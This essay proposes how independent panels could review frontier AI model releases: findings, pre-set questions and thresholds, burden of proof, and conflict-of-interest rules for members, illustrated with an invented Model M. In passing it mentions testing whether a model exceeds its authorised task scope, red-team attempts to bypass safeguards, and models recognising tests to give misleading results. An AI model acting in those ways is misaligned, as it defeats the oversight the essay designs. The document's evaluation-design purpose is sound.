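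The objections about secrecy, incumbents and delay apply mostly to a badly designed system, and a legislature could meet them with published criteria, a high threshold and a deadline. The objection about foreign and open-weight models applies even to a well-designed one. It weakens the case for a veto over models that only match what is already available, but has little effect on the case for a veto over models well ahead of all others, which are also the most likely to pose new dangers.

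No such law exists in the US, and the present administration has shown little interest in one. The most practical start for a first panel is for the boards of one or two developers to require their companies to answer its verdicts in writing. This would take little time and would leave a public record of how often a company overruled the panel and what happened afterwards. A legislature could use that record to judge whether such panels deserved more power.

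### The findings open to a panel

Whatever its authority, a panel should have more choices than yes and no. OpenAI planned different access to Astra for three groups of users, and a panel that could only approve or reject the model would have had to treat all three alike. Members with doubts about one group's access would have had to block a useful product or accept a risk they thought unnecessary.

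De Mooy proposes that each government review end with written reasons and one of five results: permission to proceed, permission with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Restriction makes sense only for a body with that power. A release panel can manage with four findings if it treats insufficient evidence as a form of refusal.

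Refusal means that the evidence doesn't support release to any of the proposed users. The panel should state whether it found the model too dangerous or the evidence too thin. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the panel wants two more weeks of testing or thinks the model should never be released. If the evidence was too thin, the panel should name the missing tests and give a date by which it will review the results.

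Limited access allows release to named kinds of user, such as hospitals or security firms that need to find flaws in their own software. The panel has to publish the criteria for access. The 100 or so organisations with early access to US frontier models got it under unpublished criteria, which invites suspicion of favouritism even if officials chose well. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, define eligibility by what an organisation does. A hospital or a local bank could then show that it qualified without knowing anyone in government.

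Release with conditions opens the model to the public as long as the developer keeps certain safeguards in place. Every condition should be something an outsider can check. For example, the panel could require the developer to keep a named filter switched on and to report each failure within a set number of days. A condition such as "Maintain strong protections against misuse" is too vague to check. If the panel has only advisory power, it should also say who will do the checking, since it has no inspectors of its own.

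Full release means that the panel asks for nothing beyond the configuration described in the evidence file. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can still add a safeguard or withdraw the service later. Publishing downloadable weights is irreversible, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies, so the panel can't rely on conditions or limited access after publication. A panel that approves a model as an online service should therefore treat publication of the weights as a separate request and ask for evidence of what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

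## Writing the questions in advance

A panel chooses between refusal, limited access, conditional release and full release by answering a list of questions, so the people who write the questions strongly influence the result. NIH gave each of its panels five or six questions. For an AI release, the organisers should settle the list before any panel member sees a test result.

### Why the questions come first

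Suppose a model breaks into 3 of 20 test networks. If nobody has set a limit beforehand, people who favour release will find reasons to accept anything under 5, and opponents will find reasons to insist on zero. Both sides may be sincere. Agreeing on a limit before the test makes this much harder, which is why medical researchers register the main outcome of a clinical trial before it starts. Risk-management standards use the same order. Ziosi and colleagues place the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses risks. OpenAI partly reversed that order in August 2026, when it began rewriting its framework after announcing that Astra might be at the Critical level.

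A fixed list also limits the developer's control over the discussion. The developer knows the model best and supplies most of the evidence, and without a list it will naturally talk about the tests that went well. If the panel has asked about something else and the developer has no answer, everyone can see that the answer is missing.

Discussions also drift, even when the questions are fixed. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on medical software and similar products, had its questions in advance when it met in November 2024. The FDA's transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 1 Conference* (2024), shows members answering the second part of a question when they were supposed to be discussing the first. Later the chair, Ami Bhatt, had to remind them to talk about generative AI because their answers had broadened to AI in general. One member raised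 insurance payments while admitting that the point had nothing to do with the question. Bhatt could bring the discussion back because she had an agreed text to point to.

With a fixed list, the evidence may reveal a danger that nobody thought to ask about. The organisers can allow for this by ending the list with an open question and setting up a public procedure for amending it.

### Drafting, comment and the lock

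The organisers should appoint a small drafting group with no financial ties to the developer or its competitors. For a model with cyber skills, the group might include a network defender, an evaluation designer, a statistician, and someone who can speak for the people a serious attack would hurt. The panel members should read the draft but not write it, so that they have no stake in defending the wording.

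Having panel members read the questions in draft matters because unclear questions are easy to miss. When the FDA presented its first question in 2024, Thomas Radman of NIH pointed out that it mixed models that stay fixed after training with models that keep learning. The chair agreed to separate them in the answer, but the FDA could have done this in the question itself if members had commented on a draft.

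The public should be able to comment too. The FDA opened a docket, a public file for written comments, when it announced the committee's next meeting in *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025). The notice appeared on 12 September, eight weeks before the meeting. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel to review use of AI mental health devices* reported that the committee would see comments before the meeting if they were sent by 17 October, and that the docket would stay open until 8 December. A release panel should publish the draft questions themselves and ask for comments on their wording. A two-week comment period would probably be enough.

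The developer should comment like everyone else, since it can correct factual mistakes such as an incomplete list of the model's tools. The drafting group should publish the developer's comments along with its own replies, and do the same for comments from rival developers, which may want thresholds that their competitor can't meet.

Choosing the moment to lock the questions is harder. A developer tests its model throughout training, so by the time it applies to a panel it has a good idea of which thresholds the model would pass. The organisers can reduce this advantage by setting standard thresholds once or twice a year for a whole class of models, such as hosted models with strong cyber skills. When a developer applies, the drafting group only has to fill in the details of the developer's model, which also shortens the review.

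The drafting group should lock the questions before the developer delivers its evidence file. After that, the group could still correct a serious mistake, but it should publish the reason for the change and the name of whoever asked for it. The panel would then answer both the old and new versions.

### How the FDA's questions worked

The Digital Health Advisory Committee has met twice on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), and anyone drafting questions can learn from how the two meetings differed.

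The first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, concerned medical devices that rely on generative AI. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), the agency had authorised 950 AI-enabled devices by then, and none of them was generative. With no product to put forward, the FDA (2024) wrote three broad questions, in eight parts, on evidence before sale, risk management, and monitoring after sale. It did not name a product, set a threshold or ask for a vote in any of them.

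The committee gave its clearest answers on what a manufacturer should disclose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) lists the device's intended use and setting, whether a human checks its output, the training users need, the data behind it, its known failure modes, and whether the model is locked. The committee thought a standard data sheet could hold much of this. It also wanted manufacturers to report hallucination rates (how often the system makes things up), repeatability, and stress test results, but it set no required levels.

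The committee said less about metrics. The FDA had offered examples, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, and two measures of image quality. The committee mostly repeated its earlier answer, added that manufacturers should test unusual cases, and didn't choose among the examples. On devices that send queries to an outside consumer AI service, it acknowledged the difficulty and called for new tools and frameworks.

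The question on risk management was the least successful. In one sentence, the FDA asked what new uses generative AI had made possible and what new controls they might need. The chair gave the committee ten minutes to discuss it. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, asked, "risk of what?" She hoped that harm to patients was included, because in her experience "risk management" comes to mean protecting an institution's money and reputation once a patient has been harmed. FDA officials then asked whether the risk differed between tools for patients and tools for clinicians, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Either would have been a better opening question. The next morning, in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 2 Conference* (2024), Bhatt described the session as "limited in answers", which she attributed to the need for collaboration across industries.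 The vague question and the short time probably also contributed.

Even where the answers were clear, some members may have disagreed. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reported that committee members and stakeholders sometimes disagreed on the first day. The usual wording in the official summary is that the committee "generally agreed", and because there was no vote, readers can't tell how many members did.

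The second meeting, held online on 6 November 2025, dealt with generative AI for mental health. This time the FDA based its questions on a hypothetical device. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a chatbot that doctors could prescribe as therapy to adults aged 22 or over who had major depression and no therapist. The FDA asked about its benefits, risks, evidence, monitoring and labelling. It then changed the device one step at a time, asking what would happen if people with a diagnosis could get it without a prescription, if it also made the diagnosis, and if it covered several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the FDA asked about using the original device for patients aged 21 or under.

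The summary published after the meeting gave one general answer for all three non-prescription versions. The approved minutes, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), give an answer for each. For people who already had a diagnosis, members would consider non-prescription use only in mild cases, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They saw much greater risk in a device that diagnosed people itself, because current AI couldn't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent. They saw the highest risk in the version for several conditions. They expressed "strong discomfort" with non-prescription or autonomous use by young people.

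The second set of questions worked better because members had a particular product, user and change to consider, and could rank the versions. But the members still didn't say how much evidence was enough. The minutes mention "a very high evidentiary bar" and large, well-controlled trials, but give no number of patients or acceptable rate of missed crises, and the FDA hadn't asked for either. That is reasonable for an agency that wants advice before it sets its own requirements, but a release panel has to reach a finding.

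### From "Is it safe?" to a question with an answer

Model M is a fictional frontier model, and all the facts about it are invented. Version 1.0 has fixed weights. Its developer wants to offer it to any paying adult as a hosted service, through an app and a programming interface, and doesn't plan to publish the weights. M can run code, browse the web and work unattended for up to eight hours. Its safeguards are refusal training, a filter that checks both requests and answers for help with cyberattacks, and monitoring of customers' accounts. In early tests, M found unknown flaws in real software more often than any model on the market. An outside laboratory confirmed that its chemical and biological skills were no better than those of existing models. The developer has offered early access to 150 vetted organisations that defend computer networks.

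Panel members who agree on the evidence could still vote differently on the obvious question, "Is Model M safe?" One member might take "safe" to mean that M will never help a criminal and answer no. Another might consider what criminals can already do without M and answer yes.

A better question starts by naming the system's exact version, safeguards, tools, users and form of release, because each can change the answer. At the FDA's 2024 meeting, the radiologist Nina Kottler reported on a generative system that drafted radiology reports. An expert review of 3,000 reports found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts, but in only about 1% after a radiologist had edited them (the minutes also give 0.5%). A question about the system's error rate would therefore need to specify whether a radiologist edits the drafts. The form of release can include a trial stage. Steven Posnack, a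 US health department official, suggested to the same committee a "prescale" phase in which a device would run at limited scale before it went nationwide.

Next, the question has to name the harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a developer has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. For M, the harm is that a moderately skilled attacker could break into networks that would otherwise have been out of reach. The question then needs a threshold, a comparison and a statement of who has to prove what. With these added, it might read:

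> Has the developer shown that moderately skilled attackers using Model M 1.0 as a hosted service, with its filter on and its coding and browsing tools available, would complete at most ten percentage points more of a fixed set of attacks than they would with the best model already on sale?

The words "has the developer shown" put the burden of proof on the developer, and this can decide the outcome. Suppose that in a trial attackers complete 34% of their attempts with M and 30% with the existing model, with about 330 attempts in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point difference (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −3 to 11 points. The developer has not shown that the difference is ten points or less, so M fails. If critics had to prove that M exceeds the limit, M would pass on the same result. With about 500 attempts in each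 group and the same four-point difference, the top of the interval would be just under ten points, and M would pass under either rule. The burden of proof should fall on the developer because it controls access to the model and can pay for a larger trial.

### What to compare the release with

The choice of comparison can matter as much as the threshold. If the panel compares M with a world that has no AI models, M will look very dangerous, but refusing to certify it wouldn't remove the other models. If M isn't released, attackers will use whatever else they can get and defenders will have to do without M, so marginal risk is the right starting point.

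The comparison with the best model on sale also needs limits. Suppose each new model may add up to ten points to attackers' success rate compared with that model. After five releases, the rate could be 50 points higher, even though every model passed. Stelling and colleagues warn of this gradual decline in standards. A second comparison, with the tools available on a fixed date, limits the total increase. OpenAI's use of 2021 as its baseline for biological weapons has this advantage.

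The drafting group must also decide which existing tools count. Rival models on public sale and weights that anyone can download should count. A model that only vetted security firms can use should not, because ordinary attackers don't have it. A model that a rival has announced but not released should not count either, because developers could then justify their releases by pointing to one another's plans. The list of tools should be locked at the same time as the questions.

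### Could outsiders apply the developers' thresholds?

A panel could save work by borrowing thresholds that developers already use, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity or Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significantly helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns helping more capable groups make novel ones.

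Outsiders could use the Critical level to show that a model is dangerous. If M broke into a series of realistic copies of bank and power-company networks on its own, few experts would dispute the result. Outsiders would find it much harder to show that a model is below the level, because the definition refers to flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems but gives no number and no standard for their defences. OpenAI had the same difficulty in August 2026, when it announced only that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. By the launch on 3 September, it had classified Astra as Critical.

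CB-1 is somewhat easier to test in principle. Researchers can give one group of novices the model and another group ordinary sources, then compare how well each does on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. They still have to decide how large a difference counts as "significant" help and whether success on harmless tasks predicts success with dangerous ones.

CB-2 depends mostly on expert judgement, since nobody can responsibly run an experiment in which people try to create a new weapon. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model could be very helpful with known weapons and of little use for new ones. But an outsider with only the definition and the test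 results could easily have concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2.

These thresholds also serve a different purpose from a panel's. A company uses them to determine when it needs stronger safeguards, and a model at the Critical level can still go on sale, as Astra did that September. A panel can use them to choose which models to examine, but it needs thresholds with numbers and a named test to decide on release.

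### Who should set the thresholds

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help to set thresholds as well as check whether a model has crossed them. Companies have written most of the existing thresholds, although the risks fall on everybody. The law doesn't let food and drug manufacturers decide alone what is safe enough. The paper also cites a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the highest of the measures against systemic risk, and some added that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them. Newman and colleagues don't regard cross-industry bodies as independent, because frontier developers provide nearly all the funding. The Standards Authority planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might face the same objection.

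Some people in the industry accepted part of this argument years ago. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that safety standards come from processes that involve many kinds of stakeholder and allow rapid revision. Rapid revision is difficult when many groups have to agree.

The main objection is that most people have no basis for saying how many test networks a model may break into. This is true, but a threshold combines two decisions. The first is how much risk of a serious attack to accept in return for a useful product, and engineers have no special authority over that. The second, which test result corresponds to that risk, is a matter for specialists. A citizens' group or a legislature could make the first decision every year or two, and the drafting group could then translate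 it into numbers.

Comparisons with human skill would help the public with the first decision. Few people can interpret a score on a hacking test, but most can form a view on whether anyone with a credit card should be able to use a system that hacks as well as an expert. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) record that Bernardo Bizzo, asked about performance thresholds at the meeting, said the radiology monitoring programme he had presented would rate AI tools by level of clinical skill.

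The translation into numbers is the weak point, because nobody can yet say with much confidence how much a system with a given test score would raise the yearly chance of a major attack. Newman and colleagues recommend margins of safety for this reason, so the drafting group should set the number stricter than its best estimate. The wider public might choose looser thresholds than the experts would, since many people want the product and few expect to be victims. The case for involving them is that they bear the risk, and it holds whichever thresholds they choose.

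### Six questions for Model M

The drafting group for the invented Model M locks the six questions below, all of which concern version 1.0. The numbers are also invented, and a real group would have to defend its own.

1. With its safeguards off, can M find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help? Threshold: M breaks into at least 2 of 20 realistic copies of bank, hospital and power-company networks that the developer has never seen. If M stays below this level, the panel can skip questions 3 and 5.
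2. In the configuration for public release, how much does M add to what moderately skilled attackers can already do? Threshold: at most 10 percentage points more completed attacks than with the best model on sale when the questions lock, and at most 25 more than with the tools available on 1 January 2026. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be within each limit.
3. Do the safeguards hold when people try to get round them? Threshold: after 1,000 hours of trying, outside testers have found no single method that gets usable help with more than 5 of 100 prohibited tasks.
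4. Does M stay within the task and the systems that its user has authorised? Threshold: M makes no attempt to go beyond them in 1,000 long tasks.
5. Have software makers had time to repair the flaws that M can find? Threshold: fixes are available for 90% of the serious flaws that M finds in 50 widely used programs. Until then, only the 150 vetted organisations may have access.
6. Does the evidence point to a severe harm that the first five questions leave out? Threshold: at least one test result or documented incident supports the concern, and the harm could be severe by OpenAI's definition, with thousands of deaths, for example.

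The developer has the burden of proof on the first five questions. For question 1, it has to show that M is below the threshold, or the panel will treat M as having the capability. Because M already finds more flaws than any model on the market, the developer may well concede that M has the capability and concentrate on the safeguards.

Question 4 is less strict than it sounds. If M makes no unauthorised attempt in 1,000 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At a million such tasks a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 unauthorised attempts daily. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure. The drafting group has to decide whether the added assurance justifies the extra testing or whether to rely on monitoring to catch the remaining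 cases.

Question 6 exists because no test programme can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Peter Elkin, a medical informatics professor on the FDA committee, raised this worry in 2024 about AI devices performing tasks nobody had formally tested. A developer can't disprove every danger that someone might imagine, so the burden of proof is reversed for this question, and a panel member who raises a new concern has to identify the evidence for it. If the panel agrees, it delays its finding for a fixed period, publishes a seventh question with its own threshold, and asks the developer for the missing test.

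## Choosing the members

The six questions for the invented Model M show why selecting a panel is difficult. A penetration tester, someone who breaks into networks with the owners' permission, could judge whether the 20 test networks in question 1 resemble a real bank or hospital. But she may have former colleagues at M's developer or hope to work there. A patient whose hospital once shut down after a cyberattack has no such ties and knows how an attack can affect patients, but he couldn't tell a realistic test network from a crude one. The organisers have to choose the members before locking the questions, because the members are supposed to read the draft.

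### Impartiality, knowledge and representation

To keep its panels impartial, NIH chose members with no stake in the topic and no public position on it, so neither side could complain that the panel had made up its mind beforehand. But such members depend on witnesses for their knowledge of the topic. If almost nobody outside the developer has used a model, the only well-informed witnesses may be the developer's own.

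The FDA chooses panel members mainly for their knowledge. A specialist can notice what is missing from a file. If M's developer reported that the model had failed to break into any of the 20 networks, an evaluation scientist would ask how long M had for each attempt and whether anyone had tried to improve its tools. A juror might not think of either question. But specialists tend to share the assumptions of their field, and the largest employers in AI are the companies under review.

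The case for including affected groups is that they bear the risk. They also notice things that specialists take for granted, as the consumer representative Melissa Clarkson did when she asked the FDA's digital health committee "risk of what?" However, people who represent those with a stake usually have a stake themselves. A strict NIH rule would exclude a patient whose hospital shut down, especially if he had since campaigned for tighter controls on AI.

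### Few specialists without ties

Panel members who are both knowledgeable and impartial are hard to find because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 71% of people who finished AI doctorates in the US and Canada in 2022 went into industry and 20% into universities. In 2011, about 41% went into each. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them. She cites no source for this, but it is plausible because few universities have the access and computing power needed to test a frontier model.

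Besides being employed by a developer, a researcher may own shares from a previous job, consult for a developer or run a laboratory funded by its grants. Non-profit evaluators can depend on developers in subtler ways. Hatheway notes that METR, which tests frontier models, gets access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from companies it works with. METR may be entirely fair, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, and a panel member from such an organisation might worry about that when voting.

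### Financial ties and votes at the FDA

Research on FDA committees gives some idea of how much financial ties matter. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006), written mostly by researchers at Public Citizen, examined the agendas and transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict. Overall, 28% of members and voting consultants disclosed one, but only 1% of members stepped aside. When the researchers recalculated the votes without the conflicted participants, the margin became less favourable to the drug in most cases, but the majority never changed sides.

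In a larger study, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) compared different kinds of financial ties, using the votes and declared interests of nearly 1,400 members from 1997 to 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ significantly from those with no ties (odds ratio 1.16).

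If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for a product, these ratios imply a chance of about 60% for a member with ties only to the sponsor and 83% for one on the sponsor's advisory board. On a 13-seat panel, three members with ties only to the sponsor would add about 0.3 favourable votes on average, while three from its advisory board would add one. Such a shift would decide only close cases, but those are the cases for which people most need a panel.

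Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already think well of their products. Either way, a sponsor could gain votes if its advisers sat on the panel, so the difference matters less when choosing members. The findings support strict rules against exclusive ties to the developer and somewhat looser rules for people who have worked across the industry. They don't show that the same pattern holds in AI, where a single shareholding can be worth far more than a doctor's consulting fee.

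### Rules for handling conflicts

The simplest rule is to exclude anyone with a conflicting tie, but organisers have to decide what counts as one. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed barring anyone who currently works for industry or a government, or earns significant consulting income from either, from the UN panel's main expert committee, but admitting former employees. They also proposed working groups of 15 to 20 experts, with up to three industry-tied specialists in each, and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. This lets the panel draw on most of the industry's knowledge while leaving the main report to people without current ties.

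Disclosing members' interests excludes nobody, so the panel loses no expertise. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues compare three approaches to disclosure in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

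Disclosing a panel member's conflict of interest doesn't remove its influence and may make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive than when they didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Reviewing an AI system's safety is very different from valuing coins, but the result is a reason to combine disclosure with some limit on who may vote.

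A waiver lets a panel include an expert with a conflict of interest when it can't find anyone else with the same knowledge. US law allows the FDA to grant one when its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Waivers are reasonable in a small field, but they can easily become routine. To prevent this, the organisers should publish each waiver with a list of where they looked for someone without a conflict.

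A panel can include an industry representative who joins the discussion but does not vote. Even this has become controversial at the FDA, whose commissioner announced in April 2025 that employees of regulated companies would no longer sit on its committees except where the law requires it. For AI, the main drawback is that a representative who works for a rival could learn a good deal about the developer's model. Company staff can contribute almost as much by appearing as witnesses instead.

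A cooling-off period bars people from the panel for a fixed time after they leave a company. This weakens old loyalties, but former employees of AI start-ups often still own shares in the company, so the rule also has to require members to sell them. A cooling-off period doesn't cover people who hope to be hired later, so the panel should also ask members not to take a job with the developer for a year or so after the finding.

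Finally, somebody has to pay the members. NIH covered only travel, which works for salaried professors but not for hourly workers. If a developer paid its own panel, the members might feel obliged to it, and the developer could favour organisers with a record of lenient findings. A pooled fund avoids this. Every developer above a certain size would pay a fee set in advance, perhaps alongside governments and foundations, and an independent administrator would pay all members the same daily rate. The industry as a whole would still be paying, so the fees should be compulsory or committed for several years.

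### Lay panels in Denmark

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up to assess new technologies, adapted NIH's consensus conference for ordinary citizens. *Town Meetings on Technology* (Sclove, 1996) describes the procedure. The board advertised in newspapers and chose about 15 volunteers of varied age, education, occupation and region, none of them experts on the topic. Over two preparatory weekends, the panel read background papers and wrote its own questions, and the board used these questions to assemble a group of experts.

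The public conference lasted four days. On the first day the experts answered the panel's questions in short talks, and on the second the panel cross-examined them. The panel then wrote its report and read it out on the last day. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions. According to Sclove, conferences in the late 1980s influenced the Danish parliament's decisions to ban food irradiation except for dried spices and to leave genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme.

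Parliament had asked about policies for whole technologies, and lay people are well placed to judge those. They could also judge whether Model M's benefits justify a ten-point rise in attackers' success, and whether small hospitals would bear too much of the harm. During cross-examination, they could notice when a developer avoided a question or when two experts meant different things by "safe".

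They could not judge whether the testers had brought out M's full capabilities, whether the attackers in the trial had typical skills, or whether M behaved differently because it recognised the test. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Few specialists can detect this reliably. Lay panels handle technical disputes by listening to experts disagree, but those experts must have seen the evidence and must not all work for one company.

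A lay panel like Denmark's would therefore suit the periodic decision about how much risk to accept. For decisions about a particular model, a few lay members could sit alongside specialists.

### The UN's scientific panel

The largest recent attempt to choose independent AI experts is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses AI research in general and doesn't approve models, but its organisers faced the same selection problems. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and appointees to keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two of the 40 members could share a nationality or an affiliation. Members could not work for the UN, but the resolution did not exclude people who worked for AI companies.

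An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments could also nominate people. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General recommended a list of 40, 19 women and 21 men, based on expertise, range of disciplines and geographical balance. The General Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The US objected to the panel itself, which it considered an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because the Assembly voted on a single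 list, a country with doubts about one person could only abstain or oppose all 40.

The process produced a varied panel but didn't remove the industry's influence. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. One is Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive. When a reporter asked her in September about public warnings that AI could kill everyone, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She may well hold that view on scientific grounds, and Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with one other person, expressed a similar one. But the public can't easily tell whether a member in Barral's position is speaking as an independent scientist or as an executive.

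Oweke, who negotiated for a group of 134 developing countries when governments designed the panel, also points out that the resolution let the panel write its own rules of procedure. Several governments saw a risk in this. On the day of the appointments, the UK asked members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. At a briefing on 19 June, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

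Tucker and colleagues published a criticism of the preliminary report a week after it came out on 1 July. They say the panel has not shown that it is independent of industry or governments. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions aren't evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations, set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside, draw on pooled funding, and separate its scientific work from a secretariat run by a UN office with its own policy mandate.

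Their other main complaint is that the report plays down disagreement, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's job. The panel claims "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so readers know that some members disagree, but not which members or about what. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the complaint was not an objection to having one.

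Ressa had given a partial defence before the criticism appeared. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she told governments in June that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her candid account explains the cautious wording, but it also confirms the critics' point, because readers can't tell from the report how much further some members would have gone. The panel had also worked fast, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in the three months before the report.

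The panel does not appear to have answered the critics directly. In its earlier FAQ, the UN said that members must disclose their interests and that it neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. This answers concerns about interference by the UN, but not about the public's lack of access to the declarations. In September, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after his investigation into the panel's links with donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. An acknowledged conflict doesn't prove that the report is wrong, but it would have done less damage if the UN had published the details when it appointed the members in February.

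### Hassabis's majority-independent board

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants its board to have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that open-source developers and government would also have a say, and that the laboratories would provide most of the money. Fortune (2026) presumes that AI companies would have seats as well.

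A guaranteed majority of independent members is a stronger safeguard than the UN's disclosure rule if "independent" is strictly defined. If it only excludes people currently employed by a frontier developer, a professor with company shares and a company grant would qualify. Famous scientists bring authority, but a Turing Award winner may not know how to assess a cyberattack test, and many winners have founded, advised or worked for AI companies. The published accounts of the plan mention no seats for people whom a failure would harm. An industry-funded board without such members might set competent technical standards, but it would have a weak claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

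### Thirteen seats for Model M

The panel below for the invented Model M has 13 members, within NIH's range of 12 to 16. Three come from professions that specialise in weighing evidence, and four represent customers, patients and the public. The other six know the technology or the systems it could harm, and they are one short of a majority.

| Seat | Reason for the seat | Nominated by | Reads hazardous material |
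|---|---|---|---|
| Retired judge, as chair | Experience of running hearings and weighing rival experts | A judges' association | Yes |
| Clinical trial statistician | Questions 2 and 4 depend on sample sizes and error margins | A statistical society | No |
| Safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power | Practice in finding gaps in safety cases | An engineering academy | No |
| AI evaluation scientist | Can tell whether testers got the most out of M | Open call | Yes |
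| Researcher on the behaviour of AI agents | Question 4, and whether M recognised its tests | Open call | No |
| Penetration tester | Realism of the test networks and strength of the safeguards | A security professionals' body | Yes |
| Hospital network defender | Knows what protection hospitals have in practice | A hospital association | No |
| Open-source software maintainer | Question 5, on how quickly flaws get repaired | An open-source foundation | Yes |
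| Biosecurity specialist | Checks the finding that M adds no new biological or chemical risk | A national science academy | Yes |
| Patient representative | Patients suffer when a hospital's systems fail | Patients' groups | No |
| Small-business owner who might use M | Would lose something if the panel refused release | A small-business federation | No |
| Two adults chosen by lot | Members of the public with no organisation behind them | Lottery | No |

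The panel has two lottery seats because one lay person among a dozen professionals might find it hard to speak up. The small-business owner is there because a decision affects other people besides the victims of attacks. If M could help a small firm repair its software cheaply, refusing release would also do harm.

Each nominating body proposes three names, and a selection committee appointed by the organisers picks one. The developer and its rivals do not nominate anyone, but their staff appear as witnesses. The developer also sends someone to answer technical questions during the public sessions.

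No member may currently work for a frontier developer, directly own shares in one or take money from one. Former employees of a rival developer can fill at most two of the technical seats, and only after two years away. Anyone who has worked for or advised M's developer is ineligible, given what Pham-Kanter found about exclusive ties. The hospital defender can't come from any of the 150 organisations with early access, because a finding against wider release would leave those organisations with a tool that others lack. Almost every AI safety specialist has published views on the subject, so NIH's rule on stated opinions needs loosening here to bar only people who have taken a public position on whether M itself should be released.

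The organisers publish the chosen names and declarations before the questions are final, and anyone, including the developer, then has ten working days to object. An objector must cite a specific interest or statement, so the developer can't remove a member just for being strict. Three people who took no part in the selection decide each objection and publish their reasons. Every technical seat has a reserve in case an objection succeeds.

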